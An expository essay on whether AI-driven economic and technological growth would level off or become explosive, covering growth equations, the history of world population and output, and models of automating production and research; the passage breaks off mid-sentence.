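# Is accelerating economic and technological growth manageable or explosive, and what does the answer imply for AI takeoff?

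## What separates explosive growth from growth that levels off?

An economy invests part of each year's output in machines, buildings and research, which raise output in later years, so growth leads to more growth. In the United States, this feedback loop has produced nearly steady growth for more than a century. Output per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002). Researchers disagree about whether growth would stay steady if AI could do most human work, including research. Growth might keep accelerating without ever settling at a stable rate, settle at a somewhat higher rate than today's, or level off because some inputs are scarce.

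In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at such activities "could design even better machines". Good called the result an intelligence explosion. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, uses the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human work to AI far more capable than people, and it is called slow or fast depending on how long it takes.

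For the economy as a whole, explosive growth is usually defined by a numerical threshold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. Growth of 30% a year is roughly ten times today's rate. Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds after a disaster.

### Growth rates and doubling times

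A growth rate is an increase divided by the starting level. An economy that goes from 100 to 102 has grown by 2%, and so has one that goes from 1,000 to 1,020. Doubling time is often easier to picture. At low rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year and 23 years at 3%. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years.

Small differences in the growth rate produce enormous differences in output over time. A century of 2% annual growth multiplies output about sevenfold, while a century of 30% growth would multiply it about 250 billion times. Explosive growth, if it happens, would therefore almost certainly be temporary.

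### Four shapes of growth

Nothing so far settles whether the growth rate stays constant. Growth curves differ mainly in how their doubling time changes as they rise.

In logistic growth, the doubling time lengthens until no further doubling occurs. The S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then flattens below a ceiling. For example, an economy that grows by 2% a year when it is at a tenth of its ceiling will grow by 1.1% a year at half the ceiling and 0.2% at nine-tenths. An observer with data from only the early years would have trouble telling that there was a ceiling.

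Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it forms a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis rises in equal multiples (1, 10, 100).

In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the rate starts at 2% and doubles every 25 years, it reaches 4% in year 25, 8% in year 50 and 16% in year 75, and it passes 30% shortly before year 100. Output takes less and less time to double, but the growth rate is finite at every date.

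In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the thing growing. An economy that starts out growing at 2% a year grows at 4% when it is twice as large and at 8% when it is four times as large. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 50, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

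The last two examples both grow at 4% in year 25, so rising growth rates alone are not enough to tell which kind of curve is under way. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this point against much recent modelling of AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He notes that if some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the pattern could continue forever without a singularity, although many readers would infer a hyperbola. He also argues that this in-between kind of growth, faster than exponential but with no singularity, is the normal result when a feedback loop works in separate steps, such as one AI model helping to build the next.

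### The feedback exponent

Economists usually capture these possibilities with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^p, A is whatever is growing, perhaps output or the level of a technology, and dA/dt is its rate of change. The constant k sets the pace, and the feedback exponent p measures how strongly the current level of A feeds into further growth. Doubling A multiplies the yearly increase by 2 to the power p. Dividing the increase by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(p − 1). As A increases, the growth rate falls if p − 1 is negative, stays constant if it is zero, and rises if it is positive.

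With p below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, but A never levels off. At p = 0, A rises by the same amount every year; at p = 0.5, it rises roughly as the square of time. A ceiling requires another term in the equation, one that starts small and eventually grows large enough to stop the increase. In logistic growth, this term is a drag proportional to the square of A. Growth is exponential when p equals 1 and hyperbolic for any p above 1. No value of p produces double exponential growth, which comes from a different equation, in which the rate of change is proportional to A times the logarithm of A.

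Three economies that all start with 2% growth show how much the exponent matters and how late the difference appears. Each cell gives the growth rate at that moment and the economy's size relative to the start.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%, 1.0 times | 2%, 1.0 times | 2%, 1 times |
| 25 | 1.6%, 1.6 times | 2%, 1.6 times | 4%, 2 times |
| 40 | 1.4%, 2.0 times | 2%, 2.2 times | 10%, 5 times |
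| 45 | 1.4%, 2.1 times | 2%, 2.5 times | 20%, 10 times |
| 49 | 1.3%, 2.2 times | 2%, 2.7 times | 100%, 50 times |
| 50 | 1.3%, 2.3 times | 2%, 2.7 times | singularity |

After 25 years, the three are still similar in size. Most of the change on the right happens in the last ten years.

The time until a singularity equals one divided by the product of (p − 1) and the starting growth rate, where p is the growth exponent. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI research. With a starting rate of 2% a year, the formula gives 50 years for p = 2 and 500 years for p = 1.1, so an exponent above 1 may matter very little on any horizon that people plan for. A faster start brings the singularity closer. AI software improves much more quickly than the economy grows, and with a starting pace equivalent to doubling every four and a half months and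 p = 1.39, the formula gives about 17 months. Li and colleagues offer that figure as an illustration of the mathematics, not as a forecast.

The singularity is usually read as a sign that the model stops matching reality sometime before the date when it predicts infinite capability. Physicists treat singularities in their equations in much the same way, as a sign that something outside the model must take over. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes capability will actually become infinite. The model can still be useful before it fails. If the p = 2 economy in the table hit a ceiling at ten times its starting size, the hyperbola would still have been a fair guide for most of the way there, including much of the climb in the growth rate from 2% towards 20%.

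### Labour, capital and technology

The exponent has to come from somewhere, and in economics it comes from the production function, a rule that gives the output for any quantity of inputs. A common version, with weights that Erdil and Besiroglu use, is:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the level of technology. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Their replication argument is that a second factory with the same equipment and workforce as the first should produce just as much. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, since the same workers have to run twice as much equipment.

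Unlike labour and capital, a technology can be used in any number of factories at once, so it doesn't have to be reinvented for each one. If labour, capital and technology all double, output quadruples. This is called increasing returns, which means that output rises by a larger factor than the inputs do.

Total factor productivity (TFP), the A in this equation, is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they calculate how much output growth is explained by growth in labour and capital, and attribute the rest to TFP. If labour grows by 1% and capital by 3%, the weights above imply output growth of 1.6%. If output actually grew by 2.6%, TFP grew by 1%. This remainder also includes better management, measurement errors and anything else that affects measured output besides the amount of labour and capital, so TFP is a rough measure of technology.

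If the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, the exponent p depends on which inputs that investment can increase. If it can increase only machines, p is 0.3. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by only 23% but doubles the number that wear out and need replacing, so replacements eventually absorb all the investment and growth stops. If investment could increase labour as readily as machines, p would be 1. If it also raised technology, p would be above 1. Investment cannot increase the number of people at will, which is why AI that can do people's work matters so much in this debate.

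The elasticity of substitution, written sigma, governs how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If a product needs two inputs of equal weight, and the supply of one rises a hundredfold while the other stays fixed, sigma determines how much output grows.

- With sigma at 0, as with left and right shoes, output does not rise at all.
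- With sigma at 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no further increase in the plentiful input could ever take it beyond double.
- With sigma at 1, the value built into the production function above, output rises tenfold.
- With sigma at 2, it rises about thirtyfold.

If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. If it is 1 or above, enough of the plentiful input can raise output to any level, though at exactly 1 this takes a great deal of that input.

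### Where new ideas come from

The steady American growth rate is awkward for the simple equation. Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, a "knife-edge" value in the economists' phrase, and there is no obvious reason why history should have landed on it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, offered an explanation that needs no such luck. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicted them. The central equation of the alternative is:

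dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for their productivity. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra progress comes from more researchers working at once. It is below 1 when some effort is wasted, as when two teams pursue the same discovery. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, which happens because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

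With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technological growth slows. The growth rate holds steady only if the research workforce keeps growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That steady rate equals the growth rate of the workforce multiplied by λ/β. If λ/β were 0.5 and the number of researchers grew by 4% a year, technology would improve by 2% a year. Researchers come from the population, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

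AI that could do all the research would cut that tie to population. Research labour would then be the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI software turns computing power into useful work. Let A stand for that efficiency. L becomes C × A, and Ord puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

The feedback exponent has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, because better software now adds researchers as well as making problems harder. With C fixed, growth is hyperbolic exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

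*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes r more concretely as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In its toy example, one AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, and the next doubling lets it run four. Each doubling takes more papers than the one before, and how many more determines whether growth becomes explosive or levels off.

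| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 (three times as many each time) | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 2, 4, 8 (twice as many) | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 (one and a half times as many) | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 | 1.42 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress fizzles. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster, and the toy model reaches a singularity after eight months.

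A warning about letters is in order. Ord writes r for the feedback exponent, while Forethought and Li and colleagues write r for returns to research. Here p always means the exponent and r always means returns to research. The two are easy to confuse, since both cross from fizzle to runaway at exactly 1, and when beta is close to 1 they are nearly equal everywhere else too: p − 1 is beta times (r − 1). Li and colleagues take a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01 from the GovAI paper, and both r and p then come out at about 1.39. (A lambda above 1 is itself a departure from Jones's assumption, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.)

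### What "explosive" and "manageable" can mean

"Explosive" growth has two meanings in this literature. The first is growth of about 30% a year or more, whatever the shape of the curve. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use the second meaning, which is growth that is faster than exponential, whatever its rate. An economy that jumped to 40% annual growth and stayed there would be explosive only in the first sense. The p = 2 economy in the earlier table is explosive in the second sense from its first day, but it takes nearly 47 years to reach 30%. The word keeps the first meaning from here on.

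"Manageable" can also mean either that growth levels off or that governments, courts, firms and safety researchers can see the changes coming and respond in time. GovAI raises the second concern when it warns that an intelligence explosion could bring new risks faster than society can adapt to them. Growth can be manageable in one sense without being manageable in the other. Growth of two percent a year has no ceiling in sight, but institutions have mostly coped with it. Forethought considers a fizzle with r at 0.7, in which the first doubling of AI software takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. Progress slows from the start, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, at a time when AI can already do all AI research.

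Li and colleagues construct an example in which a policy completely removes the singularity, yet oversight falls further behind capability every year. If left alone, AI capability would grow toward a singularity, with p = 2. Society shifts a growing share of research effort from capability to oversight, approaching all of it in the limit. This lowers p to 1, so capability grows exponentially instead. But extra effort brings smaller gains in oversight research than in capability research, and new ideas get harder to find more quickly in oversight. Oversight therefore grows roughly as the square root of capability, doubling each time capability quadruples. Li and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and they caution that the ratio of oversight to capability is only an assumed measure of whether oversight is adequate.

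## Has economic growth sped up without limit before?

World economic growth has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, but in the richest countries it has hardly sped up for the last 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and a change in family size can explain both facts. For most of history, larger populations produced more ideas, and better ideas fed larger populations, so growth accelerated. Then, as people became rich, they had fewer children, and this feedback ended. Several researchers have fitted curves to the accelerating part of the record, and the curves go to infinity at dates including 2004, 2026 and 2047.

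### The doomsday curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the best known of these projections in *Doomsday* (1960). They fitted a hyperbola with a feedback exponent of about 2 to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, and the choice of a Friday the 13th suggests they were at least half joking.

On a curve of this kind, population doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves. The fit gave 2.7 billion people in 1960, 67 years before the singularity, so it implied about 5.4 billion in 1993 and 10.8 billion in 2010. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the real population in 1994 was above the curve. By 2010 it was about 7 billion, far below the curve. Li and colleagues remarked in October 2026 that the predicted date was a month away and the population was still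 finite, and that date has now passed.

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The size of the population responds slowly to a change in its growth rate, so the doomsday curve still looked accurate a quarter of a century after the peak.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory behind their equation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. He starts from an economy in which output depends on technology (A), the number of people (N) and a fixed amount of land (T). With a weight of one third on land, which he considers generous, the production function is:

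Y = A × N^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

The loop then works as follows.

1. Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls as the population rises.
2. Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. This is Thomas Malthus's assumption, and it means that population settles wherever income is just at subsistence.
3. A better plough or crop raises income for a while, until population growth has used up the gain. With these weights, a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people at the old standard of living.
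4. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, so technology improves at twice the rate.

Together these steps make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. That is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of 2, the same shape as the doomsday curve.

Kremer's data go back a million years. If growth were exactly proportional to population, the last column of this selection from his figures would be constant.

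| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1 points |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7 points |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3 points |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7 points |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | −0.1 points |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6 points |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.6 points |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5 points |
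| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7 points |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4 points |

From 1500 to 1960, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population. Before 1500 the relationship is less regular, partly because of disasters such as the Black Death. Across the whole series, Kremer found that each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and that population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The share drops to 62% when he gives more weight to longer periods, which reduces the influence of the twentieth century. But growth was accelerating before industrialization. It averaged under 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

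A correlation between population size and population growth could have other causes, so Kremer also compared places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. The larger territories began with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500, the technological ranking matched the ranking by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked the boomerang. Flinders Island came last, its inhabitants having died out. The chance of all five falling in this order at random is 1 in 120.

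This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five places, and any other advantage of a large land mass, such as more species to domesticate, would produce much the same ranking. The model also predicts the order better than the quantities. When Kremer calibrated it to the Old World's population density, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, against an estimated 0.36.

### How the loop broke

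In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to new technology. Kremer's fuller version limits how quickly population can grow, while technology improves at an accelerating rate. Once technology grows faster than population can keep up with, income per person rises above subsistence. At first, higher incomes lead to more surviving children, but beyond a certain income, population growth falls as people get richer, which ends the feedback loop between population and technology.

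Demographers call this shift to small families the demographic transition. Economists have offered several reasons for it. When wages rise, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, especially as women's pay rises relative to men's. Parents who expect education to pay off also tend to have fewer children and spend more on each. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) cites United Nations figures showing that the worldwide average fell from 5.0 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. New ideas still raised output, but population no longer grew in response.

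### Steady growth and harder ideas

What followed is clearest in the United States, where growth has held steady at roughly 2% a year. Since 1820, output per person there has grown an average of 1.7% a year. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed material life, yet any of them is hard to find on a chart of American growth.

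Over much of this period, research expanded far faster than the economy's growth rate would suggest. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divides American research spending since 1930 by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives a rough measure of how much research labour the money could buy. This research effort grew by about 4% a year while productivity growth did not rise, so each unit of effort produced a smaller percentage improvement. The paper's estimate of beta is 3.1, which means a constant rate of progress takes 3.1% more research effort for every 1% that technology advances.

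Even with a beta this high, the old loop could still have produced runaway growth. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more of every input that can multiply, and those inputs raise output again. In Roodman's example, natural resources are the only fixed input and have a weight of one tenth, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 10%. He recalculates beta as 4.0 for an economy that buys research with output, which means that sustaining the pace of progress after that improvement takes 4% more research. Since the economy has 10% more output to spend, growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

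In the same example, growth slows if the number of people is fixed. The inputs that cannot multiply now have a combined weight of 0.4, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by only about 2.5%, less than the 4% that research requires. On these numbers, the acceleration ended only because ideas became harder to find and people also had fewer children.

The weights are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. In Kremer's model, where land has a weight of one third, 1% better technology supports only 3% more people, slightly less than a beta of 3.1 requires. The modern beta may also be a poor guide to the distant past. Roodman's fit to the long historical record implies roughly constant returns to investment in technology, with no clear sign that ideas were getting harder to find.

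Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* likewise argues that a model in which ideas get harder to find gives no reason to expect growth to have sped up since 1880. The model does predict acceleration if output once again creates more researchers.

The steadiness of American growth is still a little odd. Jones's equation ties long-run growth to growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately of people, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. Part of the explanation must be that research effort grew much faster than the population, because the country devoted a rising share of its resources to it. That share cannot rise forever. If it levels off and nothing else adds researchers, the equation implies that growth will slow, and that the 2% rate was a long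 transition rather than a permanent rate.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman made the most careful statistical attempt to fit a single curve to the whole record. He used gross world product, the output of the world economy, which he puts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power, less a small allowance for decay, plus random shocks. Shocks have lasting effects, since a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever would have built on it. The best fit gives a feedback exponent of 1.55, lower than Kremer's but well above 1.

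He then simulated thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BC. A few took off millennia earlier than ours and others much later, and actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median singularity came in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson calculates that the model implies a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043. The chance of never reaching a singularity was about 1 in 10^69, but that figure depends on the model's structure being right, so it is very little evidence about the real world.

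Roodman shows where that structure fails. For each date, he refitted the model to earlier data only, then checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, but they are grouped by period. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier curve implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

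The date also depends on which data are fitted. Adding estimates from before 10,000 BC and using annual figures after 1950 moves the median to 2060. Fitting population instead of output moves it to 2175, presumably because births have fallen. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fitted separate periods and found that growth from AD 500 to 1000 implied a singularity around 2100, whereas growth from 1300 to 1950 implied one in the late twentieth century.

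### One curve or a few steps?

Much of the early record is educated guesswork. Estimates of population after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and earlier ones rest on archaeology. The totals agree fairly well, but scholars have borrowed from one another for decades, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Income figures are less reliable still. Roodman assumes $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC, and for dates before 1500 that lack an income estimate, he assumes income moved with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling after the Black Death, although historians think European incomes rose.

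Errors in the estimated level of ancient output have little effect on the projected date. When Roodman scaled the oldest figures up and down by a factor of nearly three, with smaller adjustments for later ones, the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. The shape of the curve is less certain, because his first two observations are 5,000 years apart and either a smooth acceleration or a sudden jump could fit them.

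Hanson (1998, revised 2000) argued in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that growth sped up in jumps. He described two million years of output as three eras of exponential growth, with doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. His model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage was to be expected, because his model had eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola needs only two or three.

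Hanson estimated that another jump of similar proportions would cut the economy's doubling time to about two weeks, and that it would probably begin within a century. That extrapolation rests on very few past transitions. His preferred model also overestimates recent growth. It has the industrial mode overtaking the older one in 2020, which implies world growth of about 5.5% a year, but the world economy grew 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, doubling over that period.

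The stepwise reading has still gained support. In comments on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and wrote that the data are so poor that "fancy math" may offer no more insight than verbal argument. Another participant suggested that a step could arise simply because total food is the sum of foraged and farmed food. If farming had been growing faster than foraging all along, growth in the total would have sped up noticeably only once farms supplied a large share of it.

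Research on modern productivity also favours steps, though less dramatic ones. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage, which implies a feedback exponent of 0. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A follow-up by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), *Is Growth Additive?*, finds the same pattern across countries and in professional forecasts. If these papers are right, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls between steps, and even the steady exponential growth in textbooks is too optimistic.

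If growth has sped up in steps, it would be a mistake to predict a date for explosive growth by extrapolating a smooth curve, but growth could still accelerate again. Roodman points out that Hanson's sequence of growth modes also ends in a singularity if it continues through ever faster modes. A smooth hyperbola would give more warning, because growth rates climb for decades before they become explosive. A new mode could grow inside the economy for years and still be too small to show up in the totals.

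### From people to machines

Greater output once supported more people, and therefore more inventors, but this loop stopped when richer people chose to have smaller families. AI that could do research would restore it, because greater output could be used to build more AI researchers, whose numbers wouldn't depend on family size. The historical record supports this argument. Growth seems to have accelerated for thousands of years while output could create more inventors, and it stopped accelerating in the most advanced economies after the demographic transition broke that link.

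This history is much weaker support for any particular speed. Kremer's and Roodman's exponents both come from economies in which each new inventor was a person who could farm, build and trade as well as think. A machine that can do only some of those things might produce a weaker feedback loop. The way the old loop ended is also a reason for caution. Von Foerster and his colleagues could not have known from population totals up to 1958 that growth was about to peak, because the cause was how families respond to wealth, which their equation left out.

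The historical record also includes no growth close to explosive rates. World population growth never exceeded 2.1% a year. Several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year, but they were catching up, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. No economy has yet grown by 30% a year by inventing new technology.

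## How could AI turn steady growth into explosive growth?

AI could replace people in producing goods and services, in research, or in both. Automating production would make growth faster, perhaps much faster. If AI also automated research, growth could keep accelerating.

### When machines can do the work

The usual starting point is the economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. In this model, people save a fixed share of output and turn it into machines. If the number of workers is fixed, replacing worn-out machines eventually takes up all of this investment.

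Suppose an economy with a fixed number of workers and fixed technology has 250 units of capital and produces 100 units of output a year. It invests 25 units, while 5% of its capital (12.5 units) wears out, so its capital grows by 12.5 units, or 5%. With the weight of 0.3 on capital used earlier, this raises output by only 1.5%. Growth slows every year, and output eventually levels off about 35% above its starting point.

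If machines can do the workers' jobs too, 5% more machines produce 5% more output. Investment then keeps pace with the cost of replacing worn-out machines, and the economy grows by 5% a year until something other than labour runs short. Economists write this as Y = A × K, where Y is yearly output, K is capital, and A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, here 0.4. The growth rate is the share of output saved times A, minus the share of capital that wears out each year: 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 5%.

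If each machine also becomes 2% more productive every year, the growth rate rises. The table shows annual output growth in the three cases.

| Year | Workers still needed | Machines do all the work | Machines do all the work and improve by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 5% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 5% | 12% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 5% | 19% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |

With the same 2% improvement, the economy that still needs workers would settle at a little under 3%.

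Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, growth is steady, and fast only if machines can copy themselves quickly. If A rises at a steady rate, growth is double exponential, with no singularity. They show that, under standard assumptions about savers, any fall in saving as people become much richer cannot be quick enough to stop the acceleration.

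An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is enough for explosive growth, even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers. Today the elasticity is probably 1 or lower. Full automation doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough either, because if it is possible to build machines that can do all human work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

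### What a machine worker would have to cost

Machine workers could be profitable long before they made growth explosive. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or roughly $420,000 of capital per worker. A machine that fully replaced a worker would be worth building at any price below about $1 million, according to Trammell and Korinek's rule for when firms switch to robots, with weights of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital. But a machine that cost close to that much would add very little to growth.

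Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap machine workers would have to be for growth to become explosive. This argument, one of their three for explosive growth from AI, requires no technological progress, only a workforce that investment can enlarge. In their model, output grows by at least 30% a year if a machine worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. An economy that saves 20% of its output would reach that rate if machine workers cost about $15,000 each. At the same saving rate, growth would be about 13% if they cost $50,000 and about 6% if they cost $150,000, before allowing for wear.

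Their estimate of the actual cost is $15,000, right at the limit. It assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and that computing costs what it did in 2023. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is also plausible, the economy would have to save all of its output. But the price of computing hardware was halving roughly every two and a half years, a rate that would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

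The estimate also leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each. Giving one to every machine worker would raise the required saving rate from 20% to over 80%, although a robot that worked day and night might do the job of several people. I think the calculation supports explosive growth in work done on computers, but gives much weaker support for it in physical work.

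Another difficulty is finding uses for the extra output. If the population and the economy both double, each person has as much as before. But machine workers don't consume anything, so each person would have to consume many times more goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth considerably harder if AI does not speed up research. They also point out that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output without any new technology.

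### When growth keeps accelerating

So far we have assumed that technology either stands still or improves at a fixed rate. In their argument from increasing returns, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that investment funds research as well as machines. If machines do all the work, doubling the number of machines doubles output. Doubling research also improves technology, though not by much, because ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.32 of a doubling. Doubling both kinds of investment therefore gives 1.32 doublings of output, and growth is hyperbolic whenever this number is above 1.

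With today's weight of 0.3 on capital, the same sum is 0.62, so the loop fades out. The sum would pass 1 if capital's weight rose just above 0.68, which doesn't require machines to be close to perfect replacements for workers. Trammell and Korinek find that once machines can do all production and research, growth is hyperbolic no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Automating research but not production would have a smaller long-run effect. If the returns to research are about a third, growth still fades when the population is constant. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises steady growth in technology from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

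There could still be a large burst of progress along the way. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. If the burst produced machines that could also automate production, its effect on growth would become permanent.

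Adding AI researchers could also bring higher returns than adding human ones. A laboratory that wants more human researchers usually has to hire less able ones, but it can copy its best AI as many times as its chips allow. Correcting for the falling ability of human recruits raises one estimate of the returns from a third to three-fifths. AI could also use extra computing power to build larger minds instead of more minds, and one large mind might combine ideas that no group of separate people could.

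Other considerations favour slower growth. Research may depend on data from ordinary economic activity, such as how a new machine performs in a factory, and the supply of such data grows only with the economy. Some experiments also have to be done in sequence, so extra researchers would soon have nothing to do. Finally, a firm has to earn back its research spending before a competitor overtakes it. If innovations came ever faster, the time for doing so would shrink until the research was no longer worth funding.

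Fixed natural resources would limit growth only weakly, because they earn a small share of income, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5%. If production were automated and the share were 5%, each percentage point of growth in technology would support 20 percentage points of growth in output, compared with about 1.5 today. Output would grow extremely fast, but at a steady rate. If AI also automated research, such a small resource share would not prevent hyperbolic growth, at least until resources became much scarcer.

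### A surge before full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument is about a one-off rise in output. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people move into the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Each task people still do then gets ten times as much labour, which raises output tenfold. The abundance of the automated tasks raises it another tenfold, making the total increase a hundredfold. Spread over ten years, this is growth of 58% a year. Over twenty years it is 26% a year, which would not count as explosive.

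The calculation assumes unlimited AI labour. If AI supplied only nine times as much labour as people do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. They consider this the least robust of their arguments.

The size of such a surge depends on how much people invest in it. *GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models how investment responds to what AI can do. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital to maximise the benefit from consumption over time. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and makes further investment worthwhile. But expanding too quickly wastes money, because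 each additional machine costs more when many are being built at once.

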